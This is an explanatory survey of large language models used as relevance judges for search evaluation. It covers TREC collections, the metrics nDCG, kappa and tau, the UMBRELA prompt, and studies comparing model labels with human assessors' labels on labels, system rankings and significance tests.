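# Overconfidence and Limited Contextual Understanding in LLM Relevance Judges

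## Relevance judgments, human assessors and model judges

A relevance judgment, also called a label, is a grade that records how well a document meets the need behind a search query. Search companies and researchers collect thousands of these grades to compare search systems without testing them on the public. For decades people did the grading, including assessors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), editors at search companies, and crowd workers paid by the item. Since late 2022, a growing share of the work has gone to large language models (LLMs), called LLM judges in this role, which are faster and cost much less. The value of their grades is still disputed. LLM judges tend to grade generously and to give high probabilities to grades that turn out wrong, and they often have little information about what the searcher wanted.

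### How a test collection is built

A test collection consists of a fixed set of documents, a set of queries and a file of relevance judgments, known as the qrels. Anyone with a new search system can run it on the queries, look up the grades of the documents it returns and compute a score, with no new human labour. Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, trace this method to the Cranfield paradigm, which assumes that people make the judgments.

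A query is usually a poor statement of the searcher's information need, which is what they want to find out. Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, give the example of *hubble telescope achievements*, from a 2004 collection of the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), NIST's long-running series of shared search evaluations. The query doesn't specify which achievements count, but the assessor who wrote it explained in a note that only scientific ones did, so a document solely about the telescope's faults and repairs was not relevant.

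Many experiments on LLM judges use collections from TREC's Deep Learning Track. *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) describes how NIST made the first of them. The passage task used 8.8 million short web passages from a Microsoft dataset called MS MARCO and 200 test queries. Eleven groups submitted 37 runs, each containing one system's ranked results for all the queries. Assessors could not read every passage for every query, so NIST used pooling, the most common method according to Stanford NLP's textbook chapter *Assessing relevance*. In pooling, assessors grade only the documents that at least one of several systems ranked near the top.

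NIST narrowed the 200 queries to 52, leaving out those on which the typical run failed outright or did very well. For each remaining query, an assessor graded the top ten passages of every run. HiCAL, a program from the University of Waterloo, then used those grades to predict which ungraded passages were most likely to be relevant, and showed the assessor another hundred, one at a time. The assessor continued beyond those if relevant passages kept turning up. NIST then dropped nine queries that had either fewer than three relevant passages or so many that the assessor had probably missed a good part of them. That left 43 queries with 9,260 graded passages, about 215 per query.

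The rest of the 8.8 million passages have no grade. Evaluations usually count ungraded passages as irrelevant, as *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) does on these same collections. A later system that finds a good passage the original process missed therefore gets no credit for it. LLM judges are attractive partly because they might supply these missing grades cheaply.

The assessors used four grades. The counts below are for the 2019 passages and come from *UMBRELA* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024), whose prompt appears later.

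| Grade | Name | Meaning | Passages in 2019 | In yes-or-no measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant | Has nothing to do with the query | 5,158 | Non-relevant |
| 1 | Related | On the topic, but does not answer the query | 1,601 | Non-relevant |
| 2 | Highly relevant | Has some answer, perhaps unclear or buried in other material | 1,804 | Relevant |
| 3 | Perfectly relevant | Is devoted to the query and has the exact answer | 697 | Relevant |

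Some measures require binary relevance labels. For passages, only grades of 2 or higher count as relevant, which makes 27% of the graded passages relevant. The *Overview of the TREC 2020 deep learning track* (2021) sets the threshold for whole documents at grade 1, counting a document as relevant if it provides any useful information. Binary agreement on passages is therefore not comparable with binary agreement on documents. Passages graded 1 count as not relevant in the binary measures but still earn credit in the track's main score.

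### One query, five passages

That main score is nDCG, normalized discounted cumulative gain. It adds up the grades of the passages a system returned, with less credit for a passage the further down the list it stands, and divides the total by the best total that any ordering could have reached:

DCG = g₁/log₂(2) + g₂/log₂(3) + g₃/log₂(4) + …

nDCG = DCG / DCG of the ideal ordering

Here g₁ is the grade of the first passage, g₂ that of the second, and so on. TREC usually stops at the tenth result and writes nDCG@10. (Some users of the measure replace the grade g by 2ᵍ − 1, so that a 3 is worth seven times as much as a 1. The plain grade is simpler and will do here.)

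In this example, five invented passages, A to E, are the only ones with grades for *do goldfish grow*, a real query from the 2019 track. System X returns them in that order.

| Position | Passage | Human grade | Divide by | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: pet-care advice that mentions in passing that goldfish get bigger | 2 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 2 | B: how to clean a goldfish bowl | 0 | 1.585 | 0.000 |
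| 3 | C: how fast goldfish grow, and to what size | 3 | 2.000 | 1.500 |
| 4 | D: the growth of koi, a related fish | 1 | 2.322 | 0.431 |
| 5 | E: a recipe for goldfish-shaped crackers | 0 | 2.585 | 0.000 |

The credits add up to 3.931. The ideal ordering has the grades in the order 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 and earns 3 + 2/1.585 + 1/2 = 4.762, so System X scores 3.931/4.762 = 0.825. System Y returns the same passages in the order A, D, C, E, B. It earns 4.131 and scores 0.868, which makes it the better system on the human labels.

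If an LLM judge instead gives passage B a 1 because it is about goldfish, the total for X rises to 4.562 and the ideal total, which now includes an extra 1, rises to 5.193, so X scores 0.878. Y ranked B last, where a 1 adds little, so its score changes only to 0.870. This one-grade error reverses the order of the two systems, even though the binary measures would count the passage as non-relevant either way.

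A single judging error has a far smaller effect in real collections. The gain of 0.053 for X on this query would add 0.0012 to its average over 43 queries. Errors matter more when they consistently favour one kind of passage, and hence one kind of system, than when they vary in direction.

### Measuring agreement

Cohen's kappa compares two sets of labels for the same items. The raw share of matching labels is misleading when one label is very common. If an assessor finds 10 relevant passages among 100, a judge that rejects all 100 agrees with the assessor 90% of the time and is useless. Kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

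κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed share of agreement, and Pₑ is the share expected if each judge assigned labels at random but gave each label as often as before. For the judge that rejects everything, Pₒ and Pₑ are both 0.90, so kappa is 0. In a Stanford NLP example with 400 documents, two judges both accept 300 and both reject 70, the first alone accepts 20, and the second alone accepts 10. Pₒ is 370/400, or 0.925. The first judge accepts 80% of the documents and the second 77.5%, so Pₑ = 0.8 × 0.775 + 0.2 × 0.225 = 0.665, and κ = 0.260/0.335 = 0.776.

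The adjectives used for kappa values are somewhat unreliable. The same textbook uses "fair" only for values between 0.67 and 0.8 and calls anything lower a dubious basis for an evaluation, while Faggioli and colleagues call 0.26 fair. Ordinary kappa also ignores the size of a disagreement, so on the four-grade scale, a 0 against a 3 counts as much as a 2 against a 3.

Kendall's tau compares two rankings. In this field the rankings are nearly always of systems, one by their scores on human labels and the other by their scores on model labels. Go through every pair of systems, count the pairs that both rankings put in the same order (C) and the pairs they put in opposite orders (D), and then, if there are n systems and no ties,

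τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Suppose human labels rank four systems W, X, Y, Z and model labels rank them W, Y, X, Z. Five of the six pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. The 37 passage runs of 2019 form 666 pairs, and a tau of 0.90 would mean that about 33 of them were reversed.

A judge can have a modest kappa and still produce a high tau, since errors on single passages partly cancel over many queries. But Craswell and colleagues warn that tau makes judges look better than they are, because TREC usually attracts some very good runs and some very poor ones, and almost any set of labels will rank the good runs above the poor ones. They therefore also report the largest number of places that any single run falls.

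### What an LLM judge receives and returns

An LLM judge usually receives a prompt containing a query and one passage, and returns a relevance score. Several later studies have used the prompt from UMBRELA, an open-source tool that reproduces the method Thomas and colleagues developed at Microsoft's search engine Bing. Upadhyay and colleagues ran UMBRELA on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model.

The prompt opens with the four grades, in nearly the words that NIST gave its assessors, and a further instruction restates them in terms of the topic. A passage somewhat related to the topic gets a 1, one with something very important about the topic plus extra material gets a 2, one that concerns only the topic gets a 3, and the rest get 0. The restatement changes the line between 1 and 2, which for NIST depends on whether the passage contains an answer, to whether it contains something important about the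 topic. A passage can contain something important about the topic without answering anything.

The query and the passage follow, and after them an instruction to split the problem into steps.

The first step in judging relevance is to consider the intent behind the search. Someone who types *do goldfish grow* may be choosing a tank, worrying about a fish that has stayed small, or doing homework, and the model has to guess which from those three words.

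The model must then measure how well the content matches a likely intent of the query. This wording allows for several intents and leaves the model to choose among them.

The third step is to measure how trustworthy the passage is. The prompt does not define trustworthiness and has no place for a web address or an author's name, so the model can judge this only from the text. Trust is not a criterion in NIST's four grades.

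Finally, the model must weigh these aspects by importance, choosing the weights itself, and give a whole-number final score.

The prompt's last line restricts the answer to a score "without providing any reasoning". GPT-4o therefore writes no argument before grading, so nobody can check whether it followed anything like the four steps. In the version Thomas and colleagues tested on the 2004 collection, the model at least had to write scores for match and trust before the overall score. They named their best prompt DNA, for description, narrative and aspects. The description and narrative were notes like those that came with the Hubble query. UMBRELA kept the name, but its prompt has fields only for a query and a passage.

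Before the model prints a grade, it computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). For some passage, these might be 0.01 for "0", 0.04 for "1", 0.93 for "2" and 0.02 for "3". Upadhyay and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so the model gives the most probable answer. UMBRELA records the 2 and ignores the probabilities. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses them, treating the 0.93 as the judge's confidence in its label.

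Any result about UMBRELA depends on both the prompt and the model used with it. *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (2025) uses the unchanged prompt with other large and small models. Yu and colleagues used variants of the prompt with four open models of three to eight billion parameters: Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-3-8B. Results may not carry over from these four models to GPT-4o, or from GPT-4o to its successors.

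The judging described so far is pointwise, meaning that the judge grades one passage at a time for a query. In pairwise judging, the model receives a query with two passages and picks the better one. Thomas and colleagues note that people find it easier to give a preference than an absolute grade, and a preference does not depend on where the judge draws the line between a 1 and a 2. But a model's choice may depend on which passage comes first, so Yu and colleagues presented every pair in both orders. They did not let the model declare a tie, and counted a pair as tied when the two answers contradicted each other.

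Pairwise judging also needs many more model calls than pointwise grading. For a query with 215 graded passages, pointwise grading takes 215 calls, while comparing all 23,005 pairs in both orders takes 46,010. Yu and colleagues reduced the number by sampling 20 pairs per query from each combination of best, acceptable and unacceptable passages. nDCG also needs grades, so anyone who has only preferences must first convert them into numbers.

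### How models came to do the judging

Money and time explain most of the interest in model judges. Faggioli and colleagues report that 129 systems produced a pool of more than 86,000 documents for the 50 queries of one TREC task. Judging the pool took assessors over 700 hours and cost about 15,000 US dollars, or roughly half a minute and 17 cents per document. In February 2023, the same researchers had GPT-3.5 regrade the whole pool of the 2021 Deep Learning Track, 10,828 passages, for 111.90 dollars, or about a cent each. They cite 25 cents per human judgment for a task of similar scope.

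Faggioli and colleagues published their paper when it was still unclear whether LLMs should be used to judge relevance. Its most lasting contribution is a spectrum of ways to divide the work between people and models. At one end, people make every judgment, with no more help than highlighted search terms. The next level is AI assistance, where an assessor might read a model's summary of a long document. Under human verification, a model proposes a label and a person accepts or rejects it, or two models each propose one and a person chooses. At the other end, the model judges alone. The paper presents a case for LLM judgments, a case against and a compromise, without settling on one point on the spectrum.

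Thomas and colleagues disclosed that Bing had used LLMs for most of its offline measurements since late 2022, "in conjunction with expert human labellers". They reported that GPT-4 labelled ten times as fast as a typical crowd worker, at a twentieth of the cost, and matched the preferences of real searchers better than Microsoft's own employees did. These results come from one company's prompts, contracts and data. Bing chose its prompt using labels from the people who had typed the queries, which most academic groups lack. It also had trained assessors relabel a sample of the model's output every week.

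In 2024, NIST tried four ways of grading relevance, from fully manual to fully automatic, in a track on retrieval-augmented generation, where an LLM writes an answer from passages that a search system has found. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) describes all four, which used pools from the top 20 results of 77 runs. Assessors graded some queries entirely by hand. For others, UMBRELA with GPT-4o first removed every passage it graded 0, and the assessors graded the rest without seeing the model's labels. For a third group of queries, the assessors saw the model's labels and corrected them. The fourth arrangement used the model's labels unchanged.

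The prompt for this exercise differed slightly. It no longer included the restatement by topic, and it defined the two upper grades by whether the passage contains at least part of an answer.

Fully automatic judging tempts organizers because it can cover many more queries. The assessors completed 27 queries by hand, 29 with the filter and 30 with visible labels, whereas UMBRELA graded the pools for all 301 queries, at an average of 360 passages each. The filter cut the assessors' pools by about 40% by removing passages the model graded 0, but this meant that assessors on those queries could not correct a passage wrongly graded 0.

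### Wrong labels, generous labels and unearned certainty

A single agreement rate can hide very different kinds of error. Suppose an LLM judge and a human assessor agree on 80 of 100 passages, and the judge labels ten of the others one grade too high and ten one grade too low. The average grade is still correct, and some of the errors will cancel out in the systems' scores.

Suppose instead that all 20 errors are one grade too high. The judge is still right 80% of the time, but the average grade rises by 0.2. Yu and colleagues measure this overrating separately from agreement, using the share of labels above the human grade and the mean difference between the judge's grades and the human ones. Collecting more labels from the same judge would repeat the error, not correct it. Thomas and colleagues make the same point about crowd workers who systematically misunderstand what searchers want.

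If a judge gets 20 of 100 labels wrong, a probability of 0.80 for each label matches its accuracy. If it instead gives each label a probability of 0.98, it is overconfident, because a researcher would expect only two mistakes. A judge that grades too strictly can be overconfident as easily as one that grades too generously. This does harm when a researcher uses the probabilities to decide which labels a person should check, because the 20 wrong labels have the same probability as the 80 correct ones.

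## Agreement with human assessors on labels and on system rankings

Agreement between an LLM judge and human assessors can mean that the judge gives the same labels to the same passages, or that its labels rank search systems in the same order. Researchers usually measure the first with kappa and the second with tau. A high tau is not evidence that the individual labels are right, and labels with a low kappa may still be useful for comparing systems.

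### How label errors cancel, and when they don't

As an example, the table gives the nDCG of two search systems, P and Q, on each of four queries, first with human labels and then with labels from two invented judges, A and B.

| Query | P, human | Q, human | P, judge A | Q, judge A | P, judge B | Q, judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
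| 3 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

Judge A's labels give the wrong winner on queries 1, 2 and 4. But its errors raise each system's score about as often as they lower it, and the averages exactly match those from human labels. Judge B's errors are smaller, and its labels give the right winner on all four queries. But every error favours Q by 0.08, so Q ends up ahead overall.

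More queries help with errors like judge A's and do nothing for errors like judge B's. If independent errors move a system's score by about 0.10 on a typical query, the error in the average over n queries is about 0.10/√n, which is 0.019 for 27 queries. A push of 0.08 in one direction is still 0.08 after 27 queries, or 27,000. (Had judge B added 0.08 to both systems, P would still have won. Generous labels reorder systems only if they help some systems more than others.)

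### How far people agree with each other

A model shouldn't be expected to agree perfectly with human assessors, because people don't agree perfectly with each other. Faggioli and colleagues compare their own results with a kappa of 0.52 between two sets of human labels, from work by Gordon Cormack and others. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (Fernandes and Pereira, 2026) cites another study in which people relabelled an existing dataset under various conditions and kappa ranged from 0.34 to 0.85.

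For the *NORMASTCU* collection, Fernandes, Castro and colleagues (2026) asked four auditors at Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts to grade 812 query-document pairs as irrelevant, partially relevant or relevant. The documents were the court's own rules and regulations, which the auditors had helped to curate. All the auditors who judged a pair gave it the same grade in 54% of cases, and most of these unanimous grades were "irrelevant". On 18% of the pairs, at least one auditor chose "irrelevant" and at least one chose "relevant".

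Carelessness doesn't explain all of the disagreement among the auditors. One query was *regimento interno* (rules of procedure). The court and its training institute each have such rules, and later acts have amended both. Because the auditors had no note explaining what the searcher wanted, one could reasonably accept every related act, another could accept only the main text, and a third could reject everything about the institute.

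Quadratic weighted kappa between pairs of auditors ranged from 0.55 to 0.73. This measure weights each disagreement by the square of its distance, so a 0 against a 2 counts four times as much as a 0 against a 1. These values can't be compared directly with the unweighted kappa of 0.52 above.

These disagreements usually matter much less once researchers turn the labels into system scores. The standard evidence comes from Ellen Voorhees of NIST, who compared system rankings made from different assessors' labels. Faggioli and colleagues cite a tau of 0.90 from that work for mean average precision (MAP), an older measure that uses binary labels. According to Fernandes and Pereira, Voorhees found that rankings from different assessors generally correlate above 0.9. In their account, she argued that two evaluation methods that correlate at that level should be considered equivalent, since no finer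 comparison is possible. Voorhees also took a tau below 0.8 to indicate noticeable differences. Many later papers on LLM judges use both thresholds.

Human disagreement is harmless here because it resembles judge A's errors. Faggioli and colleagues add that the disagreement must have no systematic cause, and the Brazilian data suggest that human disagreement can have one. Fernandes and colleagues ranked 15 search systems using each auditor's labels alone and compared the results with the ranking from the four auditors' averaged labels. For nDCG@10, two auditors reached taus of 0.94 and 0.92, but the other two reached only 0.54 each. Those two had left 99 and 87 pairs unjudged, compared with seven for each of their colleagues, so missing labels may partly explain their low taus. On the other hand, each auditor's labels were part of the average, which should have raised all four taus. Trained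 assessors with complete labels can be expected to reach a tau of 0.9, but a single expert working alone may fall well short of it.

### The first comparisons, in 2023

In January and February 2023, Faggioli and colleagues ran a pilot with GPT-3.5 and YouChat, a chatbot built into a search engine. They drew 1,000 topic-document pairs from TREC-8, a 1999 evaluation whose assessors had judged half of these pairs relevant. GPT-3.5 correctly labeled 90% of the non-relevant documents but only 47% of the relevant ones, and its agreement with the assessors was a kappa of 0.38. YouChat's kappa on 200 pairs was 0.07, barely better than chance.

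Their regrading of the 2021 Deep Learning Track tested both kinds of agreement on the same data. With five worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3.5 matched the assessor's exact grade on 47% of the passages. When the grades were collapsed to relevant and non-relevant, agreement was 70% and kappa was 0.26, half the human kappa that Faggioli and colleagues had cited. The model was stricter than the assessors in this test, rejecting 1,994 passages that they had accepted and accepting 1,262 that they had rejected.

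Yet the 63 runs ranked in much the same order under GPT-3.5's labels as under human labels. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) reports the same top run under both and a tau of 0.86 for nDCG@10. Clarke and Dietz also co-authored the pilot.

Thomas and colleagues got better labels from Microsoft's private version of GPT-4. They tested it on 3,000 pairs from the 2004 TREC collection. With one of their 32 prompts, 94% of the documents that the model labeled relevant or highly relevant were also relevant to the assessors. When the model labeled a document not relevant, the assessors agreed only 68% of the time. The model labeled 44% of the documents not relevant, while the assessors labeled 33% not relevant. These figures imply agreement on about 83% of the pairs and a kappa of about 0.64, well above GPT-3.5's.

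It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the model. The notes that come with the 2004 topics may have helped, and the experiment sampled documents to balance the labels. The TREC labels had also been public for almost two decades, so some may have been in GPT-4's training data. Upadhyay and colleagues raise this training-data problem and designed the 2024 TREC study to avoid it.

### The TREC 2024 study

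The organizers took fresh queries from Bing's logs around July 2024, a few weeks before submissions were due. The passages, from a collection of 113.5 million, had probably been in GPT-4o's training data, but the model could not have learned relevance labels for these queries because none existed. The queries called for long answers rather than single facts, and the organizers kept their original wording, as in *how bad did the vietnam war devastate the economy in 1968*. Nineteen teams submitted the 77 runs. NIST's assessors chose the queries that interested them, and the main comparison uses the 27 that they graded entirely by hand.

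Upadhyay and colleagues then scored every run twice over those 27 queries, once with the assessors' labels and once with the labels from UMBRELA and GPT-4o. For the tau across runs, they averaged each run's scores over the queries and compared the two resulting rankings. For the per-query tau, they ranked the runs on each query, computed a tau for each query, and averaged the 27 values.

| Measure | Tau across runs | Average tau per query |
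|---|---|---|
| nDCG@20 | 0.890 | 0.553 |
| nDCG@100 | 0.944 | 0.767 |
| Recall@100 | 0.929 | 0.829 |

(Recall@100 is the share of all known relevant passages that a run places in its first hundred.)

With no ties, a tau of 0.890 means that the two sets of labels order about 5.5% of run pairs differently, and a tau of 0.553 means that they order about 22% differently. Averaging over queries therefore removes most of the disagreement on single queries, as it did for judge A. The first column is somewhat reassuring for a researcher who wants to know which system is better overall, but one who wants to know why a system fails on particular queries has to rely on the weaker agreement in the second.

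The number of queries also affects agreement on system rankings. When Upadhyay and colleagues drew random sets of 18 of the 27 queries, the tau across runs for nDCG@20 averaged 0.811, and with nine queries it averaged 0.768. They conclude that about ten queries give reasonable correlations, though by Voorhees's standard a tau of 0.768 indicates noticeable differences.

UMBRELA and the assessors agreed much less on labels than on system rankings. For an average query, the assessors graded 172 passages irrelevant and UMBRELA graded 108 irrelevant. UMBRELA used each of the other grades more often than the assessors did: 115 passages against 73 at grade 1, 77 against 57 at grade 2, and 33 against 27 at grade 3.

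The confusion matrix, which counts every combination of human and model grade, shows that UMBRELA and the human assessors agreed little about the best passages. Both gave the top grade to 263 passages, and UMBRELA gave it to another 384 that the assessors had put at grade 2. UMBRELA averaged 33 top grades per query over 27 queries, so it must have given about 890 in all. The assessors gave the top grade to fewer than a third of those passages, and a non-relevant grade of 0 or 1 to roughly a quarter. Disagreements in which the assessor gave the higher grade were less common.

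Upadhyay and colleagues still concluded that UMBRELA's labels can replace fully manual ones for measuring runs in evaluations like TREC. More surprisingly, they found that when people worked with the model's labels, the resulting rankings were no closer to the fully manual ranking than UMBRELA's own ranking was. They wrote that the cost of keeping a person in the process brought no "obvious tangible benefits".

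That conclusion is weaker than it sounds because the fully manual, filtered and corrected labels all covered different queries. Two rankings of the same runs will differ somewhat whenever the queries differ, even if the same person judges everything. With about 30 queries in each set, this variation could easily hide a modest improvement.

The average tau per query for nDCG@20 between UMBRELA's labels and the human ones was 0.553 when the assessors worked alone, 0.616 when UMBRELA had first removed the passages it graded 0, and 0.718 when the assessors saw and corrected its grades. This increase is not clear evidence that human help works, because it measures closeness to the model, and assessors who start from a model's grade will tend to stay near it, whether or not it is right.

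Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that they had neither the money nor the time to have a second assessor judge the same queries. This is the most serious gap, because nobody knows what tau two NIST assessors would have reached on these runs, per query or overall. GPT-4o's per-query tau of 0.553 is close to human performance if two assessors would have reached around 0.6, but far behind if they would have reached 0.8.

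### Agreement about the best systems

Clarke and Dietz reanalyzed the same runs to see how well the two rankings agreed near the top. They counted 75 systems and used the human labels to select the top ones. Tau was 0.85 among the top 60, 0.51 among the top 20, and 0.56 among the top 15. In the top 20, the two sets of labels ordered 24% of the system pairs differently.

The overall tau is so much higher because, as Craswell and colleagues warned, almost any labels are enough to separate good runs from poor ones. Suppose that 50 systems fall into five tiers of ten, with wide gaps between the tiers. A judge that can recognize the tiers but guesses at random within them will correctly order all 1,000 pairs from different tiers and about half of the 225 pairs from the same tier. Its tau will average 0.82 over all 50 systems, but zero on the ten best, because they are all in the same tier.

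The TREC runs show a milder form of this. An overall tau of 0.89 for 75 systems means that about 150 of the 2,775 system pairs are reversed. Only 190 pairs (7%) are between two top-20 systems, but they account for about 47 of the reversals, nearly a third.

These pairs also matter most to researchers, who usually reuse a test collection to show that a new method beats the best existing ones. In 2024, the system that ranked first on UMBRELA's labels was fifth on the assessors' labels, and the assessors' top system was sixth on UMBRELA's. Another run ranked fifth on UMBRELA's labels and 28th on the assessors'. A University of Waterloo team had built it from LLM judgments to show that this could happen.

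Clarke and Dietz conclude that LLM labels can't replace human ones for this purpose. They are right that, on the evidence from 2024, nobody has shown that LLM labels can, but it is less clear that their figures show LLM labels can't. Scores near the top are close together and based on only 27 queries, and Clarke and Dietz concede that some of the reversals may be statistical noise. Tau among similar systems would also be lower with a second human assessor. Without one, it is hard to judge the tau of 0.51, which is bad if two people would have reached 0.8 on the same 20 systems but unremarkable if they would have reached 0.55.

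### Agreement about significant differences

Researchers usually test whether the difference between two systems' scores is statistically significant, meaning larger than chance variation between queries would easily produce. *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Otero, Parapar and Barreiro, 2025) examined whether GPT-4 labels lead to the same conclusions about significance as human labels.

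Otero and colleagues scored runs from the 2019 to 2023 Deep Learning Tracks on two sets of each year's queries, those judged by NIST's assessors and the rest, which GPT-4 had labeled for the SynDL dataset. For nDCG, tau between the two rankings was between 0.80 and 0.90. A similarity measure that depends almost entirely on the top three or four places varied much more from year to year, from 0.54 to 0.97, where 1 means identical. In 2020, 46 of the 59 runs changed places.

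Next they compared every pair of runs with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the difference between two systems on each query. They treated the human verdicts as correct. GPT-4's labels reproduced nearly all of the significant differences, but they also made 54% to 94% of the non-significant differences significant, depending on the year.

Part of the reason was that GPT-4 had labelled more queries than the assessors (157 against 43 in the 2019 data, for example), and a test with more queries can detect smaller differences. Otero and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison 200 times, using random samples of GPT-4's queries that were the same size as the human-labelled set. The nDCG results were as follows.

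| Year | Significant on human labels: also significant on GPT-4's | Not significant on human labels: significant on GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 83% | 42% |
| 2020 | 94% | 37% |
| 2021 | 91% | 36% |
| 2022 | 92% | 45% |
| 2023 | 93% | 67% |

Otero and colleagues call the right-hand column false positives and consider them a serious danger because a researcher would announce improvements that human labels don't support. The danger is real, but the column probably overstates it. The two test results in every comparison came from different queries, and two systems with a small true difference will often pass the test on one sample of queries and fail it on another, even when the same assessor judges both. The study has no baseline for showing how much of the 36% to 67% is due to GPT-4, which would require splitting the human-judged queries in half and counting how often the two halves disagree.

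The pilot by Faggioli and colleagues, which used the same queries for human and LLM labels, found the opposite effect. On nDCG@10, 74% of the pairs of runs differed significantly with human labels, compared with 69% with GPT-3.5's labels. The two experiments used different models, prompts and significance tests, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Together, they leave open whether an LLM judge makes researchers too quick or too slow to conclude that one system is better than another.

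### Results from 2025 and 2026

The next edition of the TREC track made the judging harder. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes the change from short queries to "narratives" of two or three sentences. One asks about the social impact of sport and mentions pay, inclusion, culture, business, equipment, training and mindset. The organizers used GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 nano to help divide each narrative into simpler topics, which human annotators checked. A passage's grade then depended mainly on how many topics it covered. Passages got a 2 for one topic, a 3 for two or three, and a 4 for four or more. Those with only general information got a 1, and unrelated ones got a 0. NIST's assessors graded passages for 22 narratives in this way.

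Newer models did not match their labels well. The table shows several of the organizers' own judges.

| Judge | Same grade as the assessor | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, medium reasoning, with the list of topics | 34% | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 0.15 |
| GPT-5, with the list of topics | 29% | 0.10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18% | 0.15 |

No submission did better than the first row, which belongs to an open-weight model from OpenAI. According to the submission pages, TREC's *gemini_2_5_pro* (2025) and TREC's *gpt_4-1* (2025), those two judges are UMBRELA and a variant of it. Another group's submission matched the assessor's grade 32% of the time with a kappa of 0.00, which is no better than chance. Disagreement is more likely with five grades than with four, and also when judges must count the topics in a passage, so these figures don't show that models have become worse at judging since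 GPT-4o. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both date from 2025, so the results don't cover the frontier models of late 2026.

The organizers combined the labels of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3 Thinking 32B and the two sizes of gpt-oss to rank the 46 retrieval runs, and published both the human and the automatic scores of every run. Tau between the two rankings, computed from the published nDCG@30 scores, is about 0.92 over all 46 runs, 0.81 among the top 20, 0.71 among the top 15 and 0.51 among the top ten. The top two runs were the same on both sets of labels, but the run ranked fourth on the human labels was eighth on the models' labels, and the run ranked ninth on the human labels was fifth on the models'.

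Some of the rise to 0.81 from the 0.51 that Clarke and Dietz found among the top 20 a year earlier may be real progress. But 20 runs were nearly half the field in 2025 and about a quarter of it in 2024, so the later figure includes more of the easy pairs. Agreement clearly still declines towards the top of the ranking. Upadhyay and colleagues describe the combined judge as a reliable substitute across whole runs, with more scatter on single narratives.

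*Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) also shows a gap between labels and rankings. It tested two families of re-rankers (models that reorder the first results of a search), monoT5 and Rank1, as judges on the Deep Learning Tracks. They matched or beat UMBRELA's kappa in about 40% of cases and its system-ranking correlation in about half. On the 2022 collection, the 7-billion-parameter version of Rank1 had the highest kappa of any judge, at only 0.425, while the 14-billion-parameter version had the highest tau for MAP@100, at 0.937. Larger re-rankers generally produced better system rankings but not consistently better labels.

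The same thing happened in Portuguese, where Fernandes and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini and the Brazilian model Sabiazinho-4 grade the auditors' 812 pairs. They ran each model with two prompts, one asking for a grade straight away and the other asking for a short rationale first. Weighted kappa ranged from 0.32 to 0.53 between models and auditors, compared with 0.55 to 0.73 among the auditors. The models agreed more with each other (0.63 to 0.91) than with any auditor, but agreement among models may reflect shared mistakes.

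Choosing the judge with the most accurate labels would have meant choosing the worst one for ranking systems by nDCG@10. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the most accurate labels. With the simple prompt, its grades were on average 0.46 away from the auditors' mean on a scale from 0 to 2, but its ranking of the 15 search systems had a tau of 0.81, the lowest of the six. Sabiazinho-4 with the rationale prompt had the least accurate labels, on average 0.66 away from the mean, but its ranking had a tau of 0.92.

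How well the rankings held up also depended on the measure.

| Measure | Tau, six model-and-prompt combinations |
|---|---|
| nDCG@10 | 0.81 to 0.92 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.83 to 0.94 |
| Precision at 10 | 0.79 to 0.87 |
| Recall at 10 | 0.77 to 0.85 |

Mean reciprocal rank depends only on the rank of the first relevant document. Precision at 10 is the share of the first ten results that are relevant, and recall at 10 is the share of all relevant documents that appear in those ten. Both count a partially relevant document as fully relevant, and both ignore the order of the ten. The auditors' averaged labels contain about 6.5 relevant or partially relevant documents per query, while GPT-5 mini's more generous labels contain about 13. A document whose label is wrongly raised from 0 to 1 adds only a little to nDCG, but it counts as fully relevant for precision. Fernandes and colleagues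 therefore recommend LLM labels for nDCG and mean reciprocal rank, and advise against them for precision and recall.

TREC's recall figure of 0.929 seems to conflict with this, but it covers the first 100 results on a collection where most queries have far more relevant passages. With 6.5 relevant documents per query and only the top ten results scored, changing a single label can move a system several positions in the ranking.

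The high taus in Portuguese deserve some caution. Eight of the 15 systems were variants of BM25, a classic method that scores documents by the words they share with the query, so the comparison contained fewer than 15 distinct systems. When Fernandes and colleagues resampled the 46 queries to see how stable the taus were, most of the intervals for the models extended below 0.9. Still, all six combinations reproduced the averaged nDCG ranking far better than the two auditors who had reached only 0.54. If the alternative to an LLM judge is one busy expert with incomplete labels, the model may well be the safer choice.

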